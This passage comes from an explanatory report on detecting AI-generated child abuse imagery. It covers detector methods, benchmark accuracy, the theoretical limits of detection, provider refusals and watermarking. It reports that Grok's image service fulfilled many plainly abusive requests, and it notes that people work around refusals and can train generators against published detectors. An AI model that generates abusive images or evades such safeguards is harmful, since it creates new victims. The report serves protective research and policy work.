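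Many models will fall between these two, and for them the decision depends on how much work it takes to restore an ability the developer removed. Researchers have measured this for harmless substitutes but could not lawfully do so for CSAM. The UK's definition of testing covers technology that someone may have adapted to create illegal images, so ministers could authorise tests of altered models as well as the versions developers release.

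## How synthetic-image detectors work and how well they perform

Nobody can screen every generator before people use it, so police, hotlines and platforms also have to deal with images of unknown origin. A synthetic-image detector estimates from the pixels whether a machine made an image. Researchers have tested detectors on millions of pictures, but almost entirely on lawful ones.

### What investigators use detectors for

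Police first need to know whether a new abuse image shows a child they could rescue. According to *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2025), determining this strains forensic units and delays the response to children suffering ongoing abuse. AI editing can add to the difficulty by erasing details of a genuine picture that would help investigators identify the child or the place.

A detector's score can help officers decide which images to examine first, though it can't establish whether an image is synthetic. The score can also help them sort the files on a seized computer, since some countries' laws treat photographs and generated images differently. If a company or hotline includes the score in a report, the police can use it to prioritize the report when it arrives.

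Companies rarely label the AI-generated files they report. Between January 2023 and December 2025, NCMEC staff labelled more than 158,000 files in CyberTipline reports as AI-generated, while the companies that sent the reports labelled just over 11,000. Part of the gap arose because companies could not flag individual files until October 2023, but they could do so for more than two years after that. Some companies may have recognised AI material without flagging it, so the gap doesn't measure how much they failed to recognise. Police would have received most of these files without a label if NCMEC had not added one.

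Even a correct label doesn't show whether an image depicts an identifiable person, which matters in law when that person is an adult. This can be hard to judge when the face is wholly generated. *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (Mai, Heine and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which software matched generated faces to real ones in the training data, but human reviewers disagreed about some of the matches, and others contained no visible face. Tattoos, skin marks and vein patterns can identify people in photographs, but it is unclear how reliable they are in generated images.

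### Traces in the frequencies

Most generators expand a compressed version of the image at the end, and this enlargement leaves traces too faint to see. A Fourier transform can reveal them. It describes a picture as a sum of wave patterns, from gradual changes in brightness (low frequencies) to detail that alternates from one pixel to the next (high frequencies). For a row of N pixels with brightness a₀, a₁ and so on, the strength of frequency k is:

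âₖ = Σⱼ aⱼ × e^(−2πi·jk/N)

A row of two pixels, 3 and 1, has frequency strengths of 4 and 2, which are the sum and difference of the pixels. One way to double the row's length is to insert a zero after each pixel, which gives 3, 0, 1, 0. The strengths become 4, 2, 4, 2, so the original pattern appears twice. *Spectral Distribution Aware Image Generation* (2020) derives this result for rows of any length. The extra copy remains unless the generator smooths the enlarged picture enough to remove it.

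In a whole image, such copies can appear as regularly spaced peaks in the spectrum. Mandelli, Vila-Portela and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Spectral Peaks*, found peaks in images from every generator they analysed, typically from patterns that repeat every 4, 8 or 16 pixels. They built a simple detector that measures only the energy at these points, and set its threshold to flag 5 per cent of real photographs. It caught all images from three of eight generators, but only 30 per cent of those from another.

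Most detectors instead learn their own cues from labelled examples, as content classifiers do. Those cues may include the peaks, but of the five learned detectors that performed well in Mandelli and colleagues' tests, only one depended heavily on them.

### The error left by reconstruction

Another family of detectors uses a diffusion model to rebuild the image. The idea is that a diffusion model can reproduce a picture more accurately if a diffusion model made it in the first place. *AEROBLADE* (2024) describes how an earlier method, DIRE, applies this:

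1. The program runs the diffusion process backwards, turning the picture into noise step by step.
2. The model removes the noise again, which produces a copy of the picture.
3. The program subtracts the copy from the original, pixel by pixel, and ignores the sign of the result.
4. A classifier, trained on such differences for real and generated pictures, gives the verdict.

If a pixel with a brightness of 120 comes back as 121, the error is 1; if it comes back as 131, the error is 11. Small errors throughout the picture suggest that it is synthetic, although the classifier also uses their pattern.

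AEROBLADE is simpler and requires no training. It passes the picture only through the autoencoder, the part of a generator that compresses images and expands them again, and measures how much the picture changes.

Reconstruction works best when the model that rebuilds the image resembles the one that made it. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) note in *Combating Pattern and Content Bias* that these methods become much less accurate on images from generative adversarial networks (GANs), an older type of generator. Some kinds of AI processing also leave a generator's traces in a genuine photograph, so a detector can mistake a picture of a real child for a synthetic one.

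### Features from large pretrained models

The most successful recent detectors start with a large general-purpose vision model, such as DINOv3 or CLIP. Stable Diffusion's first output filter also used CLIP. The large model calculates a set of numbers, called features, for each image, and a small classifier learns to use them to separate real images from generated ones. If the developer leaves the large model unchanged ("frozen"), only the classifier needs training.

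Cozzolino, Poggi and Verdoliva (2026), in *Understanding Why Foundation Models Work for Diffusion-Generated Image Detection*, trained such classifiers on 162,000 images from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and as many photographs, and tested them on ten generators, nine of which were new to the classifiers. The average AUROC was 0.849 with a version of CLIP and 0.988 with the largest version of DINOv3. Two of the ten were only months old and had quite different designs from Stable Diffusion.

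To find out what these detectors respond to, Cozzolino and colleagues added varying amounts of noise to real photographs and had a diffusion model remove it. The detectors rated the copies as more synthetic the more noise had been added, even though most copies still showed the same thing as the original. The ratings therefore did not depend mainly on visible mistakes such as a sixth finger. When the researchers swapped frequency bands between originals and copies, the low and middle frequencies affected the ratings most, which helps explain why the detectors still work well on images that have lost fine detail in processing.

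An AUROC of 0.988 in one test doesn't guarantee high accuracy in another. *Rethinking Cross-Generator Image Forgery Detection through DINOv3* (2025) reports an accuracy of only 73.4 per cent for frozen DINOv3 and 55.9 per cent for frozen CLIP on a different collection of unfamiliar generators. Researchers also disagree about whether to freeze the large model, as *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (2026) notes. In the 2025 study, adapting CLIP to the task made it worse by 6.3 percentage points, whereas Cozzolino and colleagues raised DINOv3's average AUROC to 0.995 by adding a LoRA adapter.

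### One image from upload to verdict

A detector of this kind first shrinks the picture to 224 by 224 pixels, the size the vision model expects. For a picture of 4,000 by 3,000 pixels, this reduces 12 million pixels to about 50,000, or 0.4 per cent of the original number. Other detectors cut out a small piece at full resolution, which preserves fine traces but ignores the rest of the picture.

The vision model then calculates the features f₁, f₂ and so on. The classifier multiplies each by a weight it learned in training, adds the results and a constant b, and converts the total to a number between 0 and 1:

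s = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + b

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

If s is 0.8, the score is 0.69. The detector labels the picture synthetic at the usual threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.9. The chance that the picture is synthetic also depends on how common synthetic pictures are where it came from, so a score of 0.69 doesn't mean a 69 per cent chance.

A false positive is a real photograph that the detector labels synthetic. In an abuse case, this error could lead investigators to overlook a child who needs help, so they have good reason to set a high threshold for labelling an image synthetic and to treat doubtful images as photographs.

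A threshold that suited the training data can fail badly on images from a new generator. Ali (2026), in *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection*, tested detectors on 2,000 images that people had made with OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 in the week after its release. Community Forensics, a freely available detector, caught only 7.5 per cent of them at its default threshold. A much lower threshold did separate the generated images from photographs, but a user can find that threshold only with a sample of images from the new generator.

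### Performance without retraining

Few users can retrain a detector or adjust its threshold, so Ren, Zhou and colleagues tested public detectors exactly as their developers had released them. Their February 2026 paper, *How well are open sourced AI-generated image detection models out-of-the-box*, covered 16 methods in 23 versions. The researchers used balanced samples from 12 datasets, which together held 2.6 million images, including output from 291 generators.

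The best detector, Community Forensics, had a mean accuracy of 75.0 per cent, and the worst had 37.5 per cent. The ranking changed greatly between datasets. Ren and colleagues calculated a rank correlation for each pair of datasets. The correlation is 1 if the detectors come in the same order and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated, and it ranged from 0.01 to 0.87. One detector correctly classified 99.8 per cent of the images in one dataset but only 3.2 per cent in another.

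Detectors were far less accurate on recent commercial generators. Their average accuracy was 87 per cent on ProGAN, an early GAN, and 73 per cent on Stable Diffusion 1.4, but only 24 per cent on Midjourney v7 and 18 per cent on Adobe's Firefly v4. Even Community Forensics was 35 to 42 per cent accurate on the newest commercial generators.

These exact figures are less reliable than the broad finding that performance varies enormously with the generator. One detector scored 0.2 per cent on one of the datasets. On a balanced set, where guessing should be right half the time, that would mean it got almost every real photograph wrong as well. More likely, some of the sets held only generated images, so "accuracy" there is really recall. The paper also gives the best method's mean as 78.0 per cent in its results table.

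Training images made a large difference. Ren and colleagues compared versions of one detector, AIDE, with the same design but different training data. On images from 46 generators, the version trained on ProGAN scored 4.7 per cent and the version trained on a more varied collection scored 53.5 per cent.

### Real and generated images counted separately

A single accuracy figure can hide a detector that calls almost everything real. Li, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Artificial Intelligence Generated Image Detection a Solved Problem?*, avoid this in their benchmark, AIGIBench, by reporting results for real and generated images separately. They retrained 11 detectors on images from ProGAN and Stable Diffusion 1.4 and tested them on 25 sets of images. They then repeated the test after saving the images as JPEG files with fairly heavy compression. These are the four detectors that caught the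 most generated images before compression:

| Detector | Real images recognised | Generated images caught | Real, after compression | Generated, after compression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPDetection | 73.3% | 71.5% | 91.1% | 33.0% |
| AIDE | 88.1% | 67.0% | 98.9% | 1.5% |
| FreqNet | 65.9% | 66.4% | 99.5% | 1.4% |
| SAFE | 96.8% | 63.0% | 100.0% | 0.0% |

After compression, SAFE labelled every image real. Its accuracy would still be 50 per cent, and its record on real photographs would look perfect.

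Eight of the 11 detectors also caught fewer than 10 per cent of the images from each of the five face-swap methods that Li and colleagues included. This matters for non-consensual intimate images, which often combine a real person's face with another body. On generated pictures collected from social networks, CLIPDetection did best, with 55.5 per cent, but it also mislabelled almost half the real photographs in that test. The training images showed only cars, cats, chairs and horses, so detectors trained on faces might do better.

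### Why compression, resizing and new generators cause errors

JPEG compression divides a picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and saves space by storing fine detail less precisely. This weakens the high-frequency traces that many detectors rely on. The blocks also leave a grid that can obscure the one left by the generator. Resizing blends neighbouring pixels and adds new patterns. Social networks routinely compress and resize the pictures people upload, so an image may have lost much of the evidence by the time an investigator receives it.

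Detectors that use broader cues lose less accuracy. Cozzolino and colleagues' DINOv3 detector remained fairly accurate at a JPEG quality of 55, close to the setting of 50 that Li and colleagues used, although it was trained without altered images. But strong blurring and noise made it miss many more generated images.

When an image comes from a generator that was not in the training data, its traces may be intact but the detector may not recognize them. Zhang and colleagues note that a detector may learn the peculiarities of particular generators instead of the features that generated images share. It may also learn what the pictures show. If most of the synthetic pictures in training are glossy portraits, the detector can end up classifying real glossy portraits as synthetic. File formats can mislead it in the same way, for instance if all the training photographs were JPEGs and the generated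 images were not.

Zhang and colleagues tried to reduce their detector's reliance on cues specific to particular generators or subjects. They trained a second network to recognise the generator and the subject from the detector's features, while the detector learned features that made this difficult. Trained on only 320 images, the detector was more than 80 per cent accurate on public datasets.

### Training for altered images

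The NTIRE 2026 challenge, a competition held alongside a major computer-vision conference, tested how far better training can help detectors. Gushchin, Abud and colleagues (2026), in *NTIRE 2026 Challenge on Robust AI-Generated Image Detection in the Wild*, assembled 108,750 real images and 185,750 images from 42 generators. They wrote prompts from descriptions of the real images and matched real and generated images in size and compression, so that detectors could not easily rely on subject or format. Half the test images had one to five random alterations, drawn from 36 types such as blur, noise and compression.

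The first two columns of results below are the teams' average AUROCs. The last two are rough estimates, calculated from those AUROCs, of recall at a threshold that mislabels 1 per cent of real images. The estimates assume that the scores of real and generated images follow bell curves of equal width.

| Team | AUROC, unaltered | AUROC, altered | Estimated recall, unaltered | Estimated recall, altered |
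|---|---|---|---|---|
| MICV (first place) | 0.997 | 0.972 | 95% | 65% |
| vincentlc (fifth) | 0.953 | 0.873 | 52% | 24% |
| Shallow Real (ninth) | 0.995 | 0.834 | 91% | 17% |

MICV and Shallow Real performed almost equally well on unaltered images but very differently on altered ones. The winners fine-tuned several copies of DINOv3 on millions of pictures, including images from commercial generators, and applied increasingly severe combinations of alterations during training. The second-placed team, whose results were almost identical, also trained on several levels of distortion. The fifth-placed team altered every training image and considered this a key reason for its robustness. It beat Shallow Real on altered images despite being clearly worse on unaltered ones.

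The teams also used different models and amounts of data, so their results can't show exactly how much the altered training images contributed. If the assumption about the scores is roughly right, even the winners would miss about a third of altered synthetic images at the strict threshold. The results don't show how accurate the detectors would be on abuse images, because the organisers removed explicit pictures from the real collection and based their prompts on the remaining ones.

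### When two detectors agree

An investigator can also use several detectors and require more than one to agree. Ali tried this with three public detectors on the 2,000 GPT-Image-2 pictures and 2,000 older photographs from Flickr:

| Detectors that must flag the image | Generated images caught | Photographs wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| At least one | 95.7% | 20.7% |
| At least two | 69.5% | 1.7% |
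| All three | 6.5% | 0% |

Requiring two detectors to agree removed most of the false positives but moderately reduced recall. The detectors were not fully independent, because two or more flagged a larger share of the photographs than the roughly 0.9 per cent their separate error rates would predict by chance. Ali points out that a stricter threshold on a single detector also reduces both false positives and recall, and the study did not test which approach works better.

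A commercial detector from Hive caught 84 per cent of a smaller sample of 200 generated images and flagged none of 200 photographs. It had apparently already learned to recognise GPT-Image-2, which the public detectors had not. With only 200 photographs tested, its actual false positive rate could still be as high as 1.8 per cent. The photographs dated from 2004 to 2014, so the test also doesn't show how often the detectors would mislabel the heavily processed pictures that modern phones produce.

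### How well people can tell

People vary as widely as detectors in how well they identify synthetic images. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits*, asked 1,664 participants to judge 20 portraits each, and they were right 85.2 per cent of the time on average. The generated portraits came from two systems available in July 2025. Two-thirds of the portraits in the pool were synthetic, so somebody who always answered "AI" would have scored about 67 per cent. Accuracy fell by about 0.6 percentage points per year of age among people using phones and 0.2 among those using computers.

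In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (Pavão, 2025), 165 people averaged only 54 per cent accuracy. The experiment used 120 pictures selected for their difficulty, which probably explains much of the difference. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also concludes from other studies that people often do no better than chance at spotting deepfakes. An offender who shares only the most convincing pictures is also selecting for difficulty, so the lower figures may be the better guide for investigators.

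*Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) reports that analysts became better at telling real photographs from generated ones after a training course. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May -- For Now* (2026) reviews research which found that people and detectors tend to make different mistakes, and that groups who could see a detector's result sometimes made better judgements. An analyst who examines a picture before looking at the detector's score can therefore provide a useful second opinion, especially on a compressed image that the detector has labelled real.

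## Does relying on detection lead to an arms race?

Ren and colleagues found that ready-made detectors recognise few images from the newest commercial generators. New generators keep appearing, and some researchers conclude that detection is an arms race which detectors will eventually lose. If they are right, that seems a good reason to concentrate on stopping generators from producing abuse images. But the case for prevention needs its own evidence, because people also try to get around refusals and output filters.

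### The case for an arms race

A detector learns to spot the flaws of the generators in its training data, and a new generator may not have them. These flaws usually disappear because developers want more realistic pictures, not because anyone is trying to fool a detector. *Where Detectors Fail* (2026) reports that better visual quality alone can change the images enough to cause problems for existing detectors. *Robustness of AI-Art Detectors under Generator Shift* (2026) compares this to malware detection, where new malware appears after a classifier is already in use. Detection can get worse without anyone noticing, because a synthetic image that passes as real doesn't trigger an alarm.

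Some opponents may deliberately train generators to evade detection. Bernabeu-Pérez, Lopez-Cuena and Garcia-Gasulla (2024), in *Present and Future Generalization of Synthetic Image Detectors*, warn that a published detector can serve as a training signal. They prohibit this in their own detector's terms of use, and recommend keeping detectors meant for practical use private unless publishing them has special academic or social value. Terms of use won't stop an offender, though, and secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to find out how often a detector is wrong.

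The clearest case of a detector improving a generator is the generative adversarial network (GAN), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014. A GAN consists of two networks. The generator G turns random numbers z into a picture, and the discriminator D estimates the chance that a picture is real. Training adjusts them in opposite directions:

G minimises and D maximises: average of log D(x) + average of log(1 − D(G(z)))

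Here x is a real picture. The discriminator raises the total by giving real pictures high scores and generated ones low scores. The generator lowers it by producing pictures that get high scores. If p(x) is the probability of a picture among real images and q(x) its probability among generated ones, the best possible discriminator gives it the score:

D(x) = p(x) / [p(x) + q(x)]

The discriminator gives a score of 0.75 to a picture that is three times as likely among real images as among generated ones, which pushes the generator to make such pictures more often. If the distributions of real and generated images became identical, the discriminator would score every picture 0.5 and do no better than chance.

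A GAN that fools its own discriminator may still be easy for other detectors to recognise. Gushchin, Abud and colleagues (2026) left older GANs out of the dataset of 1.43 million images they assembled in *REALIS*, partly because detectors had recognised images from two of them almost perfectly. Defenders can also use the same feedback. *Where Detectors Fail* describes using detectors to find generated images they are likely to misclassify, then training on those images. Detection improved further when the images came from several generators.

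The strongest argument that relying on detection leads to an arms race doesn't depend on any particular trick for evading detectors. In *The Unwinnable Arms Race of AI Image Detection*, Aczel, Vettor and colleagues (2025) point out that the contest is asymmetric. A generator that perfectly reproduced the distribution of real images would defeat any detector, but however good a detector is, a better generator could still appear.

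### A limit that applies to every detector

A perfect copy is an extreme case, but there is also a limit for imperfect ones. It depends on the total variation distance (TV) between real and synthetic images:

TV = ½ × Σ |p(x) − q(x)|

TV is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they have no images in common. Suppose there were only three types of picture:

| Type | Share of real pictures | Share of synthetic pictures | Difference |
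|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 10% | 50 points |
| B | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| C | 10% | 60% | 50 points |

The differences add up to 1, so TV is 0.5. A detector that labels only type C as synthetic catches 60 per cent of synthetic pictures and mislabels 10 per cent of real ones. The gap between these two rates is 0.5, the same as TV, and no other rule can produce a larger gap. In general:

recall ≤ false positive rate + TV

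Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, used this inequality to derive a limit on AUROC. Recall can't exceed 1, and averaging the highest possible recall over all false positive rates from 0 to 1 gives:

AUROC ≤ ½ + TV − TV²/2

If TV is 0.5, the best possible AUROC is at most 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.125 = 0.875. If TV is 0.1, it is at most 0.5 + 0.1 − 0.005 = 0.595, which is little better than guessing. Even the best detector may not reach these limits. In the example with three types of picture, the best detector ranks C above B and B above A, and its AUROC is 0.825.

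The limit is more severe at the strict thresholds that investigators need. At a false positive rate of 1 per cent, recall is at most 51 per cent when TV is 0.5 and 11 per cent when TV is 0.1. A detector can catch 90 per cent of synthetic images at that rate only if TV is at least 0.89.

Sadasivan and colleagues wrote about text, but the mathematics holds for any two distributions, and *Where's the liability in the Generative Era?* (2025) applies it to images. Schnell's *Who Wrote This?* (2026) gives a simpler version, also for text. If real and synthetic examples are equally common, the lowest possible average error is ½(1 − TV), or 25 per cent in the example above. More training data or a better design can bring a detector closer to this limit but not past it.

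### How close generators are to the limit

The formula doesn't show how quickly TV shrinks, or whether it will ever get close to zero. Sadasivan and colleagues assumed that more advanced language models have a smaller TV from human text. In their experiments, the estimated TV did fall between the smallest and largest versions of GPT-2, an early language model. But they acknowledge that the true TV is extremely hard to measure, and these results don't show how fast image generators are improving.

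For images, test results provide a rough check. Rearranging the formula shows how large TV must be if a detector has already reached a certain AUROC:

TV ≥ 1 − √[2 × (1 − AUROC)]

The winners of the NTIRE 2026 challenge reached an AUROC of 0.997 on unaltered images, which implies a total variation distance (TV) of at least about 0.92 between the real and generated images in that test. On altered images they reached 0.972, which implies a TV of at least 0.76. Part of this distance may come from differences in subject or file format rather than traces left by the generators, although the organisers tried to match the images. Still, the generators in that test were far from undetectable.

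When a detector fails, it may not have learned the relevant traces. On the most difficult processed images in *REALIS*, the best ready-made conventional detector had an AUROC of 0.550, close to guessing, but the best one trained on the dataset reached 0.752. Because the images were the same, the limit on what any detector can achieve doesn't explain the first detector's failure. However, 0.752 only shows that the total variation distance (TV) between real and generated images was at least about 0.3, so the true limit for such images could still be low.

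*Where's the liability in the Generative Era?* argues that real and generated images will always differ enough to be told apart. This is a hypothesis about future generators, which the mathematics does not prove. Most developers have little reason to eliminate the difference, since their customers want attractive pictures, not exact statistical copies of photographs. But photographs are changing too, and AI processing on phones may make them more similar to synthetic images.

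### Judging several images together

The limit applies to one observation, and several images from the same source provide more evidence than one. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023), a reply to Sadasivan and colleagues, showed that if the examples are independent and all come from the same source, the distance between a real and a synthetic collection approaches 1 exponentially as the collection grows.

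For example, suppose 55 per cent of synthetic pictures and 45 per cent of real ones have a slightly warm tint. The total variation distance (TV) is then 0.1, and a detector that uses only the tint of one picture has an AUROC of 0.55. If the detector instead counts the warm pictures in a collection of 100, it will find about 55 in a synthetic collection and 45 in a real one. Its AUROC rises to about 0.92, and with 400 pictures it exceeds 0.99. The number of pictures needed grows with 1/TV², so halving TV roughly quadruples it.

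*AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) points out that this result assumes known distributions and independent examples. Both assumptions are doubtful for abuse images. Pictures generated from the same request resemble each other, so a hundred of them provide less evidence than a hundred independent ones. An offender's collection may also mix photographs with generated images, and a verdict on the whole collection could hide the photograph of a child who needs help. The method is better suited to an account that posts many images from one generator than to a single file reported to a hotline.

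Schnell considers the two results compatible because one describes what happens as the distributions get closer and the other describes how much a detector can learn from the remaining difference.

### Testing the "unwinnable" race

Aczel and colleagues investigated which kinds of generated images are hardest to detect. They trained the same type of diffusion model separately on 19 image collections, then trained six detectors to distinguish the generated images from the originals. To compare detection with the complexity of each collection, they measured how much a standard image format could compress the collection. The ideal measure would be the length of the shortest program that could reproduce the collection, but no general method can calculate that length.

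| Collection | Compressed size as share of original | Average accuracy of six detectors | Smallest detector | Best detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small grey pictures of clothing | 0.40 | 76.3% | 72.6% | 94.8% |
| Skin conditions | 0.54 | 98.8% | 99.5% | 100.0% |
| Food | 0.75 | 84.8% | 57.7% | 99.9% |

On average, detection was easiest at medium complexity. Aczel and colleagues explain that a generator can copy simple images almost perfectly, while the variety in complex collections hides its mistakes. The last column suggests instead that the mistakes in complex collections were still detectable, but the smallest detector could not find them. That detector, with about 40,000 parameters, did little better than guessing on food, while a network with 11 million parameters was almost always right.

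Image size also affected the detectors' accuracy. For one collection of medical scans, the researchers compared pictures 32, 64 and 128 pixels wide. All the detectors were very accurate at the largest size, probably because the generator had trouble reproducing fine detail. In terms of the theory, the extra pixels gave the detectors more evidence, some of which is lost when a picture is shrunk.

The study's title is more pessimistic than its experimental results, in which the best detector's average accuracy never fell below 93.8 per cent. The formal proof applies only to a generator that perfectly reproduces the distribution of real images. Against such a generator, a detector could do no better than always choose the more common class, so if 70 per cent of the images were real, it would be right 70 per cent of the time. The proof doesn't show that generators will become this good.

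The experiments were also unusually easy for the detectors, because each detector was trained on images from the same generator it was tested on. Most of the images were only 32 pixels wide, and the generators were much weaker than commercial ones. Aczel and colleagues acknowledge that they studied a snapshot rather than how the race develops over time.

### Do better generators also produce better detectors?

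Bernabeu-Pérez and colleagues found some evidence that progress in generators can help detectors. They trained five detectors, each on photographs and images from a different generator or pair of generator versions. The detectors trained on the newer DALL·E 3 and Midjourney 5 and 6 caught an average of 61 per cent of images from the other four sources. The detector trained on Stable Diffusion 1 averaged 50 per cent, and the one trained on Midjourney 1 and 2 averaged 43 per cent. The researchers call this a "race equilibrium paradox", because more realistic images are harder for people to recognise as synthetic but are better training material for detectors.

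However, most of the advantage comes from two results. The detector trained on DALL·E 3 caught 97 per cent of the newer Midjourney images, and the detector trained on the newer Midjourney images caught 92 per cent of the DALL·E 3 images. Without these two tests, the detectors' averages fall to about 50 and 51 per cent, no better than the result for Stable Diffusion 1. The two generators may produce similar traces. The comparison also covers only recall, so a detector that labelled too many images as synthetic would still have scored well.

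Another result from the study may be more relevant to abuse images. Existing detectors had an average recall of 77 per cent on open generators and 45 per cent on closed ones. Detector developers can download an open model and make as many training images as they need, so defenders can also study the open-weight models that offenders customise, although a customised version may leave different traces.

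A new generator can improve a detector only if somebody retrains the detector. To study the race realistically, researchers have to train detectors on images from older generators and test them on images from newer ones. *AI-GenBench* (2025) does this with 36 generators in order of release. *Generalized Design Choices for Deepfake Detectors* (2025) adopts the same approach because tests on unfamiliar generators often ignore when those generators appeared.

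### How detectors age

Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos (2026), in *The Synthetic Media Shift*, tracked detectors on images that had circulated on X. They collected 10,866 images from 2023 to 2025 that they classified as AI-generated, mainly using notes in which X users had corrected misleading posts. For comparison, they used an equal number of real images that people had posted with misleading captions. They tested three specialised detectors and three vision-language models without retraining any of them:

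| Model | Recall, early 2023 | Recall, late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| RINE (specialised detector) | 74.7% | 39.3% |
| B-Free (specialised detector) | 70.7% | 41.7% |
| Gemma 3 (vision-language model) | 82.2% | 62.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast (vision-language model) | 61.1% | 45.7% |

All six models caught a smaller share of newer synthetic images. Their false positive rates stayed fairly stable but high, at between 15 and 31 per cent over the whole period. The labels were imperfect, but they agreed with a manual check for 91 per cent of the AI-generated images in a sample. These results are good evidence that a detector left unchanged becomes less useful within a few years.

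As generators improve, more synthetic images pass as photographs, which wastes investigators' time. Gushchin and colleagues found that image processing mainly causes the opposite error, with detectors labelling more real images as synthetic. This error is more dangerous in abuse cases, and it can happen even if no new generator appears.

Regular updates can slow the decline. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Fleet*, found that some existing detectors had become almost useless on recent generators, with accuracy as low as 0.12 per cent in one case. With only ten example images, their own method raised accuracy on one commercial generator from 20.4 to 73.1 per cent, but that is still far too low to decide a case.

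*Generalizable and Adaptive Continual Learning Framework for AI-generated Image Detection* (2026) describes a framework that retrains a detector whenever its accuracy on new images drops below 90 per cent. Retraining can make a detector worse at recognising images from older generators, so the framework also measures how much accuracy is lost on those. Developers need labelled examples from each new generator to notice a decline, and they may have none from a model that an offender has altered privately.

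Some recent detectors also work well on images from unfamiliar generators. *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* reports an average AUROC of 0.974 across 14 generators that its detector had not been trained on. The evidence supports the claim that detectors need constant maintenance, but it does not show that well-maintained ones are about to fail.

### Illegal content is a different target

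If the law bans abuse images regardless of origin, a platform can remove them without knowing whether they are synthetic. A content classifier distinguishes abusive images from harmless ones, and that difference remains as generators become more realistic. If a generator copied photographs perfectly, a synthetic-image detector could only guess, but a content classifier would work as well on generated abuse images as on photographs of the same kind.

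Realism may even help detection, because a classifier trained on photographs of abuse should recognise synthetic images more easily when they closely resemble photographs. Developers still have to update classifiers for new styles and correct their weaknesses, such as the lower recall for Black children that OpenAI reported.

Neither type of tool can determine whether an adult in an image consented. But if sharing a non-consensual image is illegal whether it is photographed or generated, a platform can act on the victim's report without first working out which it is.

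The arms race still matters to police and courts because they need to know an image's origin. But a detector's result is only one piece of evidence, alongside the files on a suspect's computer, the history of an account and what investigators know about possible victims.

### Detection comes after the image

Content classifiers and synthetic-image detectors can examine an image only after somebody has made it. If an offender sends a generated nude directly to a child as blackmail, the threat may work before any platform or police officer sees the image. Proof that the image is synthetic may help the child explain what happened, but it can't undo the fear or humiliation.

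An upload check can prevent much of the later harm by stopping an image from spreading, and hash matching can block further copies. But even a detector with an AUROC of 1 would not stop people from making abuse images for private use, so this argument for prevention does not depend on detectors falling behind generators.

### The contest over refusals

A provider that refuses requests and filters outputs also faces opponents who adapt. In some ways its task is harder than detection, because a user can reword a request in seconds, while a new generator takes much longer to develop. People seeking abuse images also want to get past the safeguards, whereas many developers of generators have no interest in fooling detectors. But the provider has advantages that most users of detectors lack.

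| | Synthetic-image detector | Refusal and filtering on a hosted service | Safeguards in an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who moves last before the image is available? | The person who makes or alters it | The provider | The person using the model |
| Who sees unsuccessful attempts? | Often only the offender | The provider | Only the offender |
| What does one failure cost? | Wasted investigation, or a real child overlooked | A new abusive image | A new abusive image, and possibly an altered model that others can use |

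On a hosted service, the provider can inspect the finished image before releasing it. A platform can recheck an old upload with a better detector, but by then other people may have copied it.

The provider of an image generator sees failed requests, so it can suspend an account before the user finds a request that works. By contrast, somebody with a private copy of a detector can test images without anyone noticing. Running the detector only on its developer's computers reduces this advantage, because the developer can limit and monitor its use.

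One successful abusive request is often more harmful than one synthetic image that a detector misses, because it creates a new image and perhaps a new victim. A low failure rate alone therefore does not show that refusal has solved the problem. However, the provider may have a record of the request, the upload and the account, which can help it prevent further abuse and assist the police.

A provider refusing requests can also accept more false positives than police detecting synthetic images. The inequality for recall applies to refusal too if p and q describe harmless and abusive requests. Suppose TV is 0.5 in both cases. Police who accept a false positive rate of 1 per cent can catch at most 51 per cent of synthetic images. A provider that accepts a rate of 20 per cent among borderline requests could in theory catch as many as 70 per cent of abusive ones. The provider's mistakes would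 deny some users a harmless picture, but police with the same rate would misclassify one in five photographs of real children as synthetic.

These advantages depend on the provider using them. Grok's operators could inspect and block images before release, yet the service fulfilled many plainly abusive requests. Refusal also protects people only from the service that refuses, and someone turned away by one provider may use an open-weight model instead. After publishing the weights, that model's developer cannot block requests or images on copies that people run themselves. Once such a model has produced an abuse image, stopping the image from spreading depends mainly on content classifiers, hash matching and victims' reports, whether or not anyone can tell that it is synthetic.

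## Watermarks and provenance records

Synthetic-image detectors rely on traces that generators leave by accident, and a new model may not leave the same ones. Developers can instead have a generator mark its images deliberately, with either a watermark, which is a hidden signal in the image itself, or a provenance record, which is a signed note attached to the file. Either can still work as images become more realistic, because the developer adds it to each new model. This design measure makes later detection easier, but only for images from generators whose developers take part.

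### A watermark step by step

The signal can go in at several points. *Tree-Ring Watermarks* (2023) describes a method that hides a pattern in the random noise from which a diffusion model starts. To find the pattern, a program runs the diffusion process backwards and examines the recovered noise. *Gaussian Shading* (2024) uses the starting noise to hide a string of bits. Fernandez, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *The Stable Signature*, built their mark into the decoder, the part of a generator that expands the compressed image into pixels:

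1. The researchers train two networks together. One hides 48-bit messages in pictures, and the other, the reader, recovers them even after cropping or compression. Only the reader is needed later.
2. The provider draws a key, which is a random string of 48 zeros and ones.
3. A program fine-tunes the decoder until the reader finds the key in the pictures it produces. A second training objective keeps these pictures close to those of the original decoder. This takes about a minute on one graphics processor.
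4. To check an image, the reader extracts 48 bits and the program counts how many agree with the key. If the count reaches a set threshold, the program treats the image as marked.

The threshold has to be below 48 because editing can change some of the bits. In an unmarked image, each bit should agree with the key half the time, like a coin toss. With a threshold of 40, the chance of a false match is:

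[C(48,40) + C(48,41) + … + C(48,48)] / 2⁴⁸ = 465,174,935 / 281,474,976,710,656 ≈ 0.00000165

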